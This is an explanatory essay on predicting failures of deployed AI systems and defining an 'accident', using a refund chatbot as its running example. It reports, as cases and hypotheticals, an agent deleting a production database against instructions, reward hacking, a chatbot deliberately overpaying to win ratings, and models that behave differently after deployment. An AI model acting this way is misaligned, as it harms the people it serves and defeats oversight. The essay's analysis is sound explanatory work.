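# Predicting failures of deployed AI systems, and what counts as an accident

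## Failures, hazards, harm and accidents: the basic terms

People deploy an AI system when they put it to work on real tasks, as opposed to training or testing it. Deployed systems sometimes fail, and some failures cause harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database against its instructions, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. After events like these, people tend to ask whether anyone could have predicted the failure and whether it was an accident. The two questions are related because AI safety researchers in 2016 defined an accident as a case in which a deployed system produced harmful and unexpected results. Safety engineers, regulators and courts have their own definitions, and their terms for failures and dangers overlap but don't match exactly.

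An invented example helps distinguish these terms. An online shop runs a customer-support chatbot on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The chatbot can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer who bought a $30 kettle and a $150 coffee machine in one order wants to return the kettle.

### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error,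 or what investigators judge to be the cause.

In the shop, the order database returns two figures for the kettle, the item price and the order total, but the shop's written instructions to the model are just "refund the amount". That ambiguity is the fault. It is dormant most of the time, because the two figures are the same when an order has a single item. The kettle order can activate it. The model then writes 180 instead of 30 in the refund request, and this wrong number is the error. The service has failed only when the payment goes through and $180 leaves the shop's account.

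Many errors never get that far. A simple check that compares each refund with the price of the item would stop this one. But an error can remain in a system for a long time before anyone sees its effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of language-model agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, usually by calling other software) back to the earliest mistake behind each failure. The median mistake came 18% of the way into the run, and the median distance from the mistake to the visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. A language model did the tracing, so these figures are rough, but the general pattern of early mistakes and late symptoms fits the older theory.

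People can disagree about whether something was a failure. If the shop's instructions had mistakenly told the chatbot to refund the whole order whenever a customer returned one item, the chatbot would have followed its specification and still done something no shopkeeper wants. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too and place the fault in the specification. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. Rabanser and colleagues think the difficulty is greater for AI agents, because an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, or produce an acceptable-looking result that breaks an unwritten rule.

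### Hazards, harm and near misses

A system can fail without hurting anyone, and it can be dangerous for months before it fails. Safety engineers call the dangerous condition itself a *hazard*. Many of them use the definition in Thomas (2013), *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*: a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. In the shop, the hazard is that the chatbot can issue a refund without anything checking the amount against the order. This hazard existed at launch, before the first wrong refund, and it would remain if the shop fixed the ambiguous instruction, because another fault could still produce a wrong amount.

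*Harm* is the injury, damage or loss that follows. The shop has lost $150. Suppose it notices after ten days and takes the money back, but the customer has already spent it. Her account goes into overdraft and her bank charges a fee, so she too has suffered a loss from a failure that at first seemed to benefit her. How minor a harm can be and still count is a matter of choice. A standard handbook of hazard analysis gives a list of sample losses, reproduced in documentation from the software organisation Eclipse, that begins with loss of life and ends with loss of customer satisfaction. By that list, irritating a customer could count as harm.

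A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the chatbot requests the $180 refund, but the payment fails because the customer's card has expired. The shop had no safeguard and avoided the loss by luck. Avižienis and colleagues call this "unintentional redundancy", as opposed to the redundancy that engineers build in on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues describe another case that fits, in which an airline's service agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller really is the account holder, so no harm results, but an impostor who guessed a reference could also have avoided the check. Near misses are valuable as warnings, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting as one of the lessons that AI might draw from older safety-critical industries.

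*Incident* is the broad term used in databases and laws. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses it only for actual harms and calls potential dangers "AI hazards", while some other definitions include events that could have caused harm. Legal duties depend on the difference. *Accident* is narrower because it excludes intended harm. If a fraudster talks a shop's chatbot into refunding an order he never placed, the shop has had an incident, but hardly an accident. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, make the same distinction between intentional failures, which attackers cause, and unintentional ones. Avižienis and colleagues would narrow the word further. They note that engineers usually call every non-malicious mistake accidental, but they argue that some very harmful mistakes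 are not accidents, because the people who made them lacked the competence for the job they had taken on.

### The model and the system around it

So far "the chatbot" has meant both the *model* and the deployed *system*. The model is the trained network that turns text into more text. The system includes the model, the shop's instructions, the order database, the refund tool, and the ordinary software that connects them. Wang and colleagues call this software the harness. It assembles the text that the model receives, calls the tools, tracks the task's progress and schedules checks. The users and the operator are outside the system. The operator here is the shop, which may have bought the model from another company and may know little about how that company trained it.

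The distinction matters because the wrong refund started outside the model, in a sentence that a shop employee wrote and a database that returned two plausible numbers. In the theory of dependable computing, the chain can repeat, because a component's failure becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it. In Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, activation leads from fault to error, propagation from error to failure, and causation from one failure to the next fault. So when a database returns yesterday's prices, the database has failed, and the stale price is an external fault for the chatbot.

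Such outside faults can make an agent perform much worse even when its model is unchanged. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed software between agents and their tools to corrupt, delay or withhold the tools' replies, in a mix modelled on fault reports from public repositories. They ran 25 tasks on two models of the same family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three different harnesses. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and harness, so in most cases a user would have received an answer, but a much worse one. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile because it is heavy on faults that persist until someone repairs them,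 so the 60% drop should not be read as an estimate of the effect under ordinary conditions.

The harness can also fail without the model contributing to the failure. In 26 of the 58 runs of one multi-agent system that Wang and colleagues examined, the model provider's content filter shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone who read only the final answers would blame the model for all 26. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a plain text search of the logs, so the count does not depend on a language model's judgement.

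### Why the same question can get different answers

Ordinary software does the same thing whenever it gets the same input in the same state, but a language model usually does not, because its text is chosen partly at random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A reply consists of many draws, and each one changes the text on which later draws depend. Suppose that, when the model reaches the amount in the kettle refund, it gives the correct amount, "30", a probability of 0.999 and "180" a probability of 0.001. The same query will then produce the right refund 999 times in a thousand on average, and a tester who sent it a thousand times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the wrong one (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

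Operators can turn the randomness down. At a setting called temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever the model allowed it, ran every task five times, and still got different outcomes from run to run. They point to the arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same moment. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can be enough to swap them. (Most reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offer no such setting, and those ran with their normal sampling.)

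Engineers knew long before language models that some faults are hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults *elusive* because they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests, and report that most of the faults left in large, complex software are of this kind. An engineer who recreated the right combination could see the fault occur. The kettle refund is harder to reproduce, because even if she recreates the whole conversation, the chatbot will most likely act correctly.

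### Kind, rate and instance

"Could they have predicted it?" can be asked about the *kind* of failure, its *rate*, or the *instance*, meaning the particular case in which it occurs.

The kind of failure is often easy to predict. An engineer at the shop who reads the instruction "refund the amount" next to a database with two amounts can predict wrong refunds without running anything. She could also have learned to expect them from published tests. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on a simulated customer-service benchmark, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common type of rule violation for every model. The benchmark had only 26 usable tasks and a language model judged the violations, so the exact frequencies are not a reliable estimate for a real shop, but some wrong charges or refunds are very likely there.

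She needs data to estimate the rate. Suppose she finds that one in a thousand refund requests ends in a wrong payment, and the shop receives 5,000 requests a day. She should expect about five wrong refunds a day. If the cases are independent, about 98 days in a hundred will bring between one and ten. This is a good prediction, and she can budget for it, but it holds only for the kind of traffic she measured. Before Christmas, people buy more things per order, so the ambiguous instruction applies more often and the rate goes up, even though nobody has changed the chatbot. Horvitz and colleagues note that performance figures are statistics over many cases and differ between settings and workloads. Rabanser and colleagues go further and doubt that one can yet speak of a failure rate for open-ended agents in the strict engineering sense, because nobody can specify in advance what such an agent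 will encounter. A rate does make sense for a refund chatbot, because its task is much narrower.

She cannot say which five customers it will be, partly because she does not know who will write in tomorrow. Even if she had tomorrow's messages, she could do little better, because the outcome for each risky one still depends on a random draw that has not happened yet.

Not every AI failure is like this. Rabanser and colleagues contrast two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, every time. Their measure of *outcome consistency* distinguishes the two. For a task with success rate *p* over repeated runs it is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, because each of its tasks has a *p* of either 0 or 1. The second scores (0.2)², or 0.04. One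 can predict individual failures of the first agent by finding the tasks it fails, and send those tasks to a human, but the second has no fixed set of failing tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, so in this respect real agents are a good deal like the second. The measure is a poor guide to rare failures, though. The kettle query, with *p* = 0.999, has a nearly perfect score of 0.996 but still produces about five failures a day at 5,000 requests a day.

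Whether a failure is "unexpected" therefore depends on the person. The engineer expected five wrong refunds today and got five, but the customer with the overdraft expected none. The shop's manager may not have read the engineer's memo, and the company that trained the model may never have heard of the shop. A claim that a failure came as a surprise should say who was surprised and by what, since the engineer foresaw the kind of failure and its rate but not that this customer would be among the five. On the 2016 definition, the overdraft looks like an accident from the customer's side and perhaps not from the engineer's. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson avoids this difficulty in a 1995 definition, quoted by Peter Ladkin, which defines an accident as "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)". Which failures can people expect, which people can expect them, and does it matter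 for calling them accidents?

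## What AI safety researchers mean by an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gives two wordings of its definition of an accident. The abstract defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...". The body defines an accident as a situation in which a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it produced "harmful and unexpected results".

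Amodei and colleagues treat the two wordings as equivalent, which they are for most of their examples. But people often expect results they do not intend. The shop's engineer expects about five wrong refunds a day. All five are accidents under the abstract's wording, because they are unintended. Under the other wording, whether they are accidents depends on whether "unexpected" refers to the kind of failure or to the instance.

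Both wordings compare the outcome with what the designer wanted, so an accident doesn't require a malfunction. A system can follow its designer's instructions exactly and still have an accident if those instructions were wrong. The definition doesn't include the wishes of users and bystanders, and critics later objected to that.

### Where the design went wrong

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their subject with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Its designers train it with an *objective function*, a formula that scores its behaviour and that training pushes it to maximise. The paper lists five research problems, and the robot can cause trouble in a different way under each:

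- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight*: the robot cannot ask people about every stray object, and it throws away somebody's phone.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
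- *Distributional shift*: the robot uses its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The paper sorts these problems by where the process went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. One can check for this by imagining that the robot has learned perfectly from unlimited data. If it would still break the vase, more training won't help, because the objective doesn't penalise broken vases. In scalable oversight, the designer could judge every case correctly, but it is impractical to do so often enough, so the robot has to extrapolate from a few judgements. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and a robot with perfect beliefs about the world would behave well, but this robot is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

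Later research has concentrated on the learning end of this scheme, at least in journals and conference proceedings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. (They searched in November 2023 and left out most preprints, where a lot of safety work appears first.)

The scheme is less useful for the original kettle refund, which came from an ambiguous instruction and an unchecked payment. The 2016 paper's definition also covers other implementation errors related to machine learning, but a missing check in ordinary software is hardly one of those.

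The vase example also helps clarify what "unexpected" means. Amodei and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to anticipate such problems. A designer who thinks of vases can easily subtract points for breaking them, but an office also contains sockets, walls and many other things she would need to consider, and she cannot list them all. Subtracting points according to how far the room has changed from its initial state doesn't work either, because the robot will then score best by also preventing changes that other people try to make.

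So designers have been able to expect side effects as a kind of failure since at least 2016, even though they can't say which object will break. If an accident had to be unexpected in kind, researchers could reduce the number of accidents just by describing them, without preventing any harm. The definition makes more sense if "unexpected" refers to the individual failure.

### Accident, misuse and structure

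By 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided risks into two groups. *Misuse* risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. *Accident* risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Under this definition, a failure can be an accident whether or not anyone expected it.

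*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that dividing risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm. People who think about misuse look for ways to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology from them, while people who think about accidents look for a more careful or competent engineer. Both groups assume that changing one agent's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. The paper holds that this is often false, and adds a *structural* perspective for situations in which changing any single agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. It compares these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

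Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI makes it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state may fear that its weapons would not survive, and in a crisis this fear puts pressure on even a defensive government to escalate early. The AI would have worked as its makers intended, nobody would have misused it, and the fighting might not involve AI at all.

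Competition and incentives can also affect how a system behaves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which a self-driving car's emergency brake had been turned off because engineers worried about how the car would look beside its competitors. The crash was still an accident under the two-way division into accidents and misuse, since the car did something its makers did not want. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structural" to describe causes further back, so an event can be an accident and also have structural causes. Later authors often list structural risk as a separate category beside accidents and misuse, which makes it look as though an event can belong to only one.

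### Accident and blame

Another objection to the word "accident" is that it is too lenient on the people responsible. Krueger (2023) makes this objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. He expects developers to deploy AI negligently, ignoring the harm to others, unless regulation prevents it. He thinks this happens by default with any technology that can harm third parties. Calling the resulting disaster an accident, he argues, makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" does not fit either, because it suggests malicious intent and almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. On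 his view, the two terms leave out the most likely case, in which people could foresee the harm and risked it anyway.

Many of the replies were about English usage. John Wentworth wrote that he associates "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", and that industrial accidents usually fit that description. Erich Grunewald pointed to aviation, where people call a crash an accident even though everybody knows that some planes will crash and manufacturers take the risk very seriously. Steven Byrnes recalled President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, whose report assigned plenty of blame. He also gave the example of a man who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and "accidentally" goes through the front door of a shop; nobody would take the word to mean that the man couldn't have known.

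Rohin Shah argued the opposite. He wrote that when a company has released a product, calling a failure an "accident" leads people to ask why the company did not deal with the problem, as they asked Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" sounds much more like an assurance that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that if the structural description were dropped, people would think it enough for developers to be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

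One commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence", but Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. Bensinger himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Seb Farquhar suggested that negligent but unintended disasters fall between what Krueger meant by "accident" and "misuse".

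Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to treating the two words as a complete division, and Byrnes agreed. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which both sides use very capable AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, even though each system does what its designers wanted and neither side is clearly a bad actor. They still disagreed about the word "accident". Byrnes wants to use it for any bad outcome where the designers never wanted the system to behave that way, however reckless they were, while Krueger holds that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

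I think most readers will agree with the replies about how the word "accident" is used, because people have used it in aviation and for Three Mile Island while also assigning blame.

 

Krueger nevertheless has a point that people quickly come to treat "unintended" as "unforeseeable". *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief written for a Washington research centre, opens with the warning that even the most advanced tools can "unpredictably fail". A policymaker who learned the term there could easily think that unpredictability was part of its meaning.

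Road safety has had a similar dispute. Olivier Coutu, another participant in the discussion of Krueger's post, reported that the field is giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that the driver meant no harm, did not foresee any and deserves no blame. He compared it to what a child says after carelessly breaking a vase. Byrnes replied that the parents would probably say "you should have been more careful", accepting that it was an accident but still blaming the child. Coutu made his claim about the field in a forum comment supported by one Forbes article, but another commenter also noted that some car insurers write "collision" and determine fault separately.

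"Crash" and "collision" describe what happened without making a claim about intent or foresight. But they don't show whether the event was deliberate, so even Coutu would speak of an "accidental collision" to make that distinction. AI has no equally plain word, because failures such as a wrong refund or a deleted database have no recognizable form in common. "Incident" is the closest, but it usually includes fraud and sabotage. A writer can avoid the dispute by saying that a harm was unintended, and then saying separately who could have foreseen it and whether they took reasonable care.

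### Systems that people expected to fail

A car crash is also the main case in the best-known attempt to test the 2016 definition against real events. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the five problems, found a deployed system that seemed to fit each, and asked what had actually gone wrong.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on hit a truck near Williston, Florida, in a fatal crash. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. Journalists focused on the vision system's failure to distinguish the white side of the truck from the sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board confirmed that the car did not recognise the danger. The car did not slow down, the collision warning gave no alert, and the automatic emergency brake did not activate.

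The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a safeguard that AI researchers call *safe interruptibility*, but he did not. The Board found that he had relied too much on the automation and had not understood its limits. It also found that monitoring his interaction with the steering wheel, as Autopilot did, was not an effective way to keep him engaged.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the vision system's failure was unsurprising. Tesla was collecting data from its customers' cars to improve its software, and they regard the product as effectively in public beta testing. Such products "were *expected* to fail". They blame the death on the lack of adequate safety measures for when the expected failure came. Even the driver's inattention was a familiar problem, because researchers had been studying over-reliance on autopilots for decades.

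Raji and Dobbe's second case is an adviser for cancer treatment based on IBM's Watson, in which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it drew its recommendations from official guidelines and journal articles. These recommendations were often too general to help in a clinic. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt to new evidence as doctors do. In 2018 the American drug regulator approved a cancer drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were far too few to change the predictions of a machine-learning system.

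Raji and Dobbe attribute the closure of the Houston project to these weaknesses, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017, so the drug cannot have been one of the reasons. The case is also an odd example of an accident. There was a hazard, and the hospital lost a lot of money, but no patient in Houston was harmed, because no physician trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients before the project ended. The driver in Florida, by contrast, trusted his system too much.

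How much of the 2016 definition still holds depends partly on Raji and Dobbe's causal claim, which they state rather strongly. The headline of the Board's press release lists driver errors, over-reliance on automation and a lack of safeguards. A vision system that had recognised the truck would also have prevented the crash. The missing safeguard was one of several causes, though Tesla could have addressed it in advance.

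The case shows that the word "unexpected" is ambiguous. Tesla's engineers could expect that the car would sometimes miss an obstacle and that some drivers would stop paying attention, so the crash was not an accident if the definition refers to kinds of failure. If it refers to individual failures, the crash was an accident, because nobody expected this car to miss this truck. The crash clearly fits the wording in the abstract, because it was unintended and harmful, and a driver monitor that does not keep drivers engaged is poor design.

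Raji and Dobbe's argument is stronger against the focus on designers. Amodei and colleagues look for the mistake only in the technical work of giving a system an objective and training it. This leaves out a driver who misunderstands a product and a manager who neglects to supervise the test drivers. Raji and Dobbe therefore ask safety researchers to study errors in ordinary engineering practice, to check their theories against real cases, and to consult the people a system affects as well as those who build it.

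They also question the assumption that designers mean well. When Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, subscribers sued over their privacy, and the harm to them came from what the company was trying to do. This is a fair complaint about what AI safety research covers, but it does not refute the definition of an accident, because Amodei and colleagues had said that privacy, fairness and several other matters were separate from the problem they were discussing.

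### Whether misaligned behaviour is an accident

In the 2016 scheme, it is an accident when the robot switches off its own vision. Most researchers today would call this *misalignment*, which means roughly that a system pursues something other than what its makers intended. Researchers disagree about whether misalignment is a type of accident or a separate category.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Google DeepMind's safety researchers no longer have a category called accidents, although Shah, the paper's first author, had earlier defended the word against Krueger. In misalignment, the AI system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent, whereas in a mistake it doesn't know that it will cause harm. In the paper's example of a mistake,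 an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

Shah and colleagues divide what Amodei and colleagues called accidents in 2016 into mistakes and misalignment, based on what the system knew rather than what the designer expected. They use "know" very broadly, so that it includes a bias the model has learned as a sort of instinct. They say that their four areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything, because the areas are meant to group risks that call for similar remedies. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. A misaligned system is more like an adversary, so they borrow methods from computer security that treat it as an untrusted insider.

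Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, adopt this distinction and keep the word "accident". They define an accident as an unintentional failure that happens even though the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices, and they separate accidents from both misuse and misalignment. When a company knows about a danger and sells the product anyway, as Ford did with the Pinto's fuel tank, they call it indifference. This partly answers Krueger's objection. But their categories leave no obvious place for a developer who is careless without knowing of any particular danger, and they themselves list inadequate testing among the causes of accidents.

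Grey and Segerie give an example of an accident from OpenAI, whose researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a version of GPT-2, an early language model. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible, and the researchers, who were asleep, noticed only when training had finished. This was plainly an accident on the researchers' side. But it also fits Grey and Segerie's description of misalignment, in which a system works exactly as programmed and pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted.

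*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word most broadly and most recently, calling all unintended harm accidental. It stresses that such harm doesn't require a malfunction, since a system may be very good at maximising a criterion that leaves out something important.

A short proof shows when a system can safely use a criterion that only approximates what people value. A policy, π, is a complete way of behaving. G_H(π) is the value people would give it, and G_S(π) is the value the system's criterion gives it. Suppose these two values differ by at most ε for every policy the system could follow. Then the policy with the highest G_S is at most 2ε worse, by people's own standard, than the best one available, because the criterion can underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one by at most ε each. If the error is at most 3 points on a 100-point scale,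 the loss is at most 6 points.

The condition is hard to meet, however, because designers know the error only for behaviour they have tested. A capable system may find an untested policy for which the criterion is wrong by 50 points. The guarantee also does not help if people's own valuation omits a critical constraint. Accidents of this type can therefore get worse as a system becomes better at its task, which one would not expect of accidents caused by incompetence.

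The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not use the word "accident" in its main headings. It lists "risks from malfunctions" between malicious use and systemic risks, and divides them into reliability challenges and loss of control. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the malfunctions include invented facts, flawed code, misleading medical advice and, hypothetically, an AI system operating beyond anyone's control. This category again combines simple errors with misaligned behaviour, but "malfunction" describes the errors better, because a system that escapes control while competently pursuing the wrong goal has not malfunctioned in the everyday sense.

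To see the differences more easily, suppose the developer of the chatbot in the kettle refund example has retrained it to get high ratings from customers. The chatbot works out in writing that the customer is owed $30 and that $180 would bring a better rating, and it pays $180. Neither the developer nor the shop wanted this, and the customer ends up with the same overdraft and bank fee as in the original example.

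| Scheme | Where this refund belongs | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident, through reward hacking | The designer did not want the result |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, possibly with structural causes | The system behaved in an unintended way |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | The system knew that the payment was wrong |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment, as distinct from accident | The system pursued a goal its makers did not intend |
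| Sienicki and Sienicki | Accidental harm | Nobody intended the harm |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction, most likely a reliability problem | The harm came from a failure of the system |

If the chatbot had confused the two figures, as in the original example, Shah and colleagues would call the refund a mistake, and Grey and Segerie would call it an accident, provided the developer had taken reasonable care. The other four classifications would stay the same, apart from the reference to reward hacking. An investigator who saw only the payment could not tell the two cases apart. Even the chatbot's written reasoning might not be enough, because a model that had learned from the ratings to give generous refunds might also "know" in Shah and colleagues' broad sense.

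The distinction is still useful for predicting failures. A chatbot that confuses two figures will probably do so about as often in a test as in the shop, as long as the test resembles the shop's traffic. Grey and Segerie also describe systems that appear aligned during training but behave differently after deployment. A good test result for such a system could be misleading.

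## Estimating how often rare failures will happen

The shop's engineer measured the rate of wrong refunds by counting them, which works when a failure is common enough to turn up in a test. Many of the failures that developers worry about most are much rarer. Tests for these end without a single failure, so developers have to estimate a rate that is low but probably not zero.

### What a clean test proves

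Suppose the engineer rewrites the ambiguous instruction, sends the chatbot 1,000 varied refund requests, and gets 1,000 correct refunds. The observed failure rate is zero, but she would be foolish to plan for zero. She can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean test became implausible. If each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* requests succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. She sets this equal to 5% and solves for *p*:

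(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations without any complications.

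The engineer's bound is 3 in 1,000. At 5,000 requests a day, that allows up to 15 wrong refunds a day, and she expected only five before she rewrote anything. Her clean test therefore doesn't even show that the rewrite helped. She would need about 3,000 clean requests to bring the bound down to the old rate of one in a thousand. (The 95% describes the method: if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. How probable it is that the rate really lies below the bound also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand.)

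The gap between testing and use gets much wider for rarer failures. A failure with a probability of one in a million per use has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 tests (1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095), but should happen about 100 times in 100 million uses. A tester who saw no failures in the 100,000 tests could only conclude that the rate was probably below 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower that bound to one in a million, she would need three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them failed.

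These estimates assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the engineer sends the same kettle request 1,000 times, she gets a bound on the failure rate for that request but learns very little about how often requests about coffee machines fail.

A bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% bounds out of caution may give bad results in further calculations. They prefer to start from everything known about the rate and carry the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism of the rule of three compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose the engineer has a list of ten kinds of failure and saw none of them in her 1,000 tests. If she gives each kind a bound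 of 3 in 1,000 and adds them up, she gets 30 in 1,000. But since none of the ten occurred, she can apply the rule once to all of them together and get 3 in 1,000. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects that doctors reported only after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is.

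### Systems that must almost never fail

The best-known use of this arithmetic in AI concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

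That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars are about as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'. Google's cars drove themselves 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving before the cars go on sale cannot by itself show that their death rate is low enough.

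A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a mailing list about system safety, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and such a fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is hardly a test any more, because other road users would already bear the risk that the test was supposed to measure. Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher who replied in the thread, defended RAND's conclusion for cases where the only evidence is accident-free driving. He also pointed out that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strictly speaking, a carmaker that updates its software every month would have to restart the count after each update.

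Aircraft engineers faced this problem much earlier, with a much stricter target. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar figure by testing. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy would have to run for over a million years before a tester could expect to see a failure, and 10,000 copies running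 in parallel would still need 114 years.

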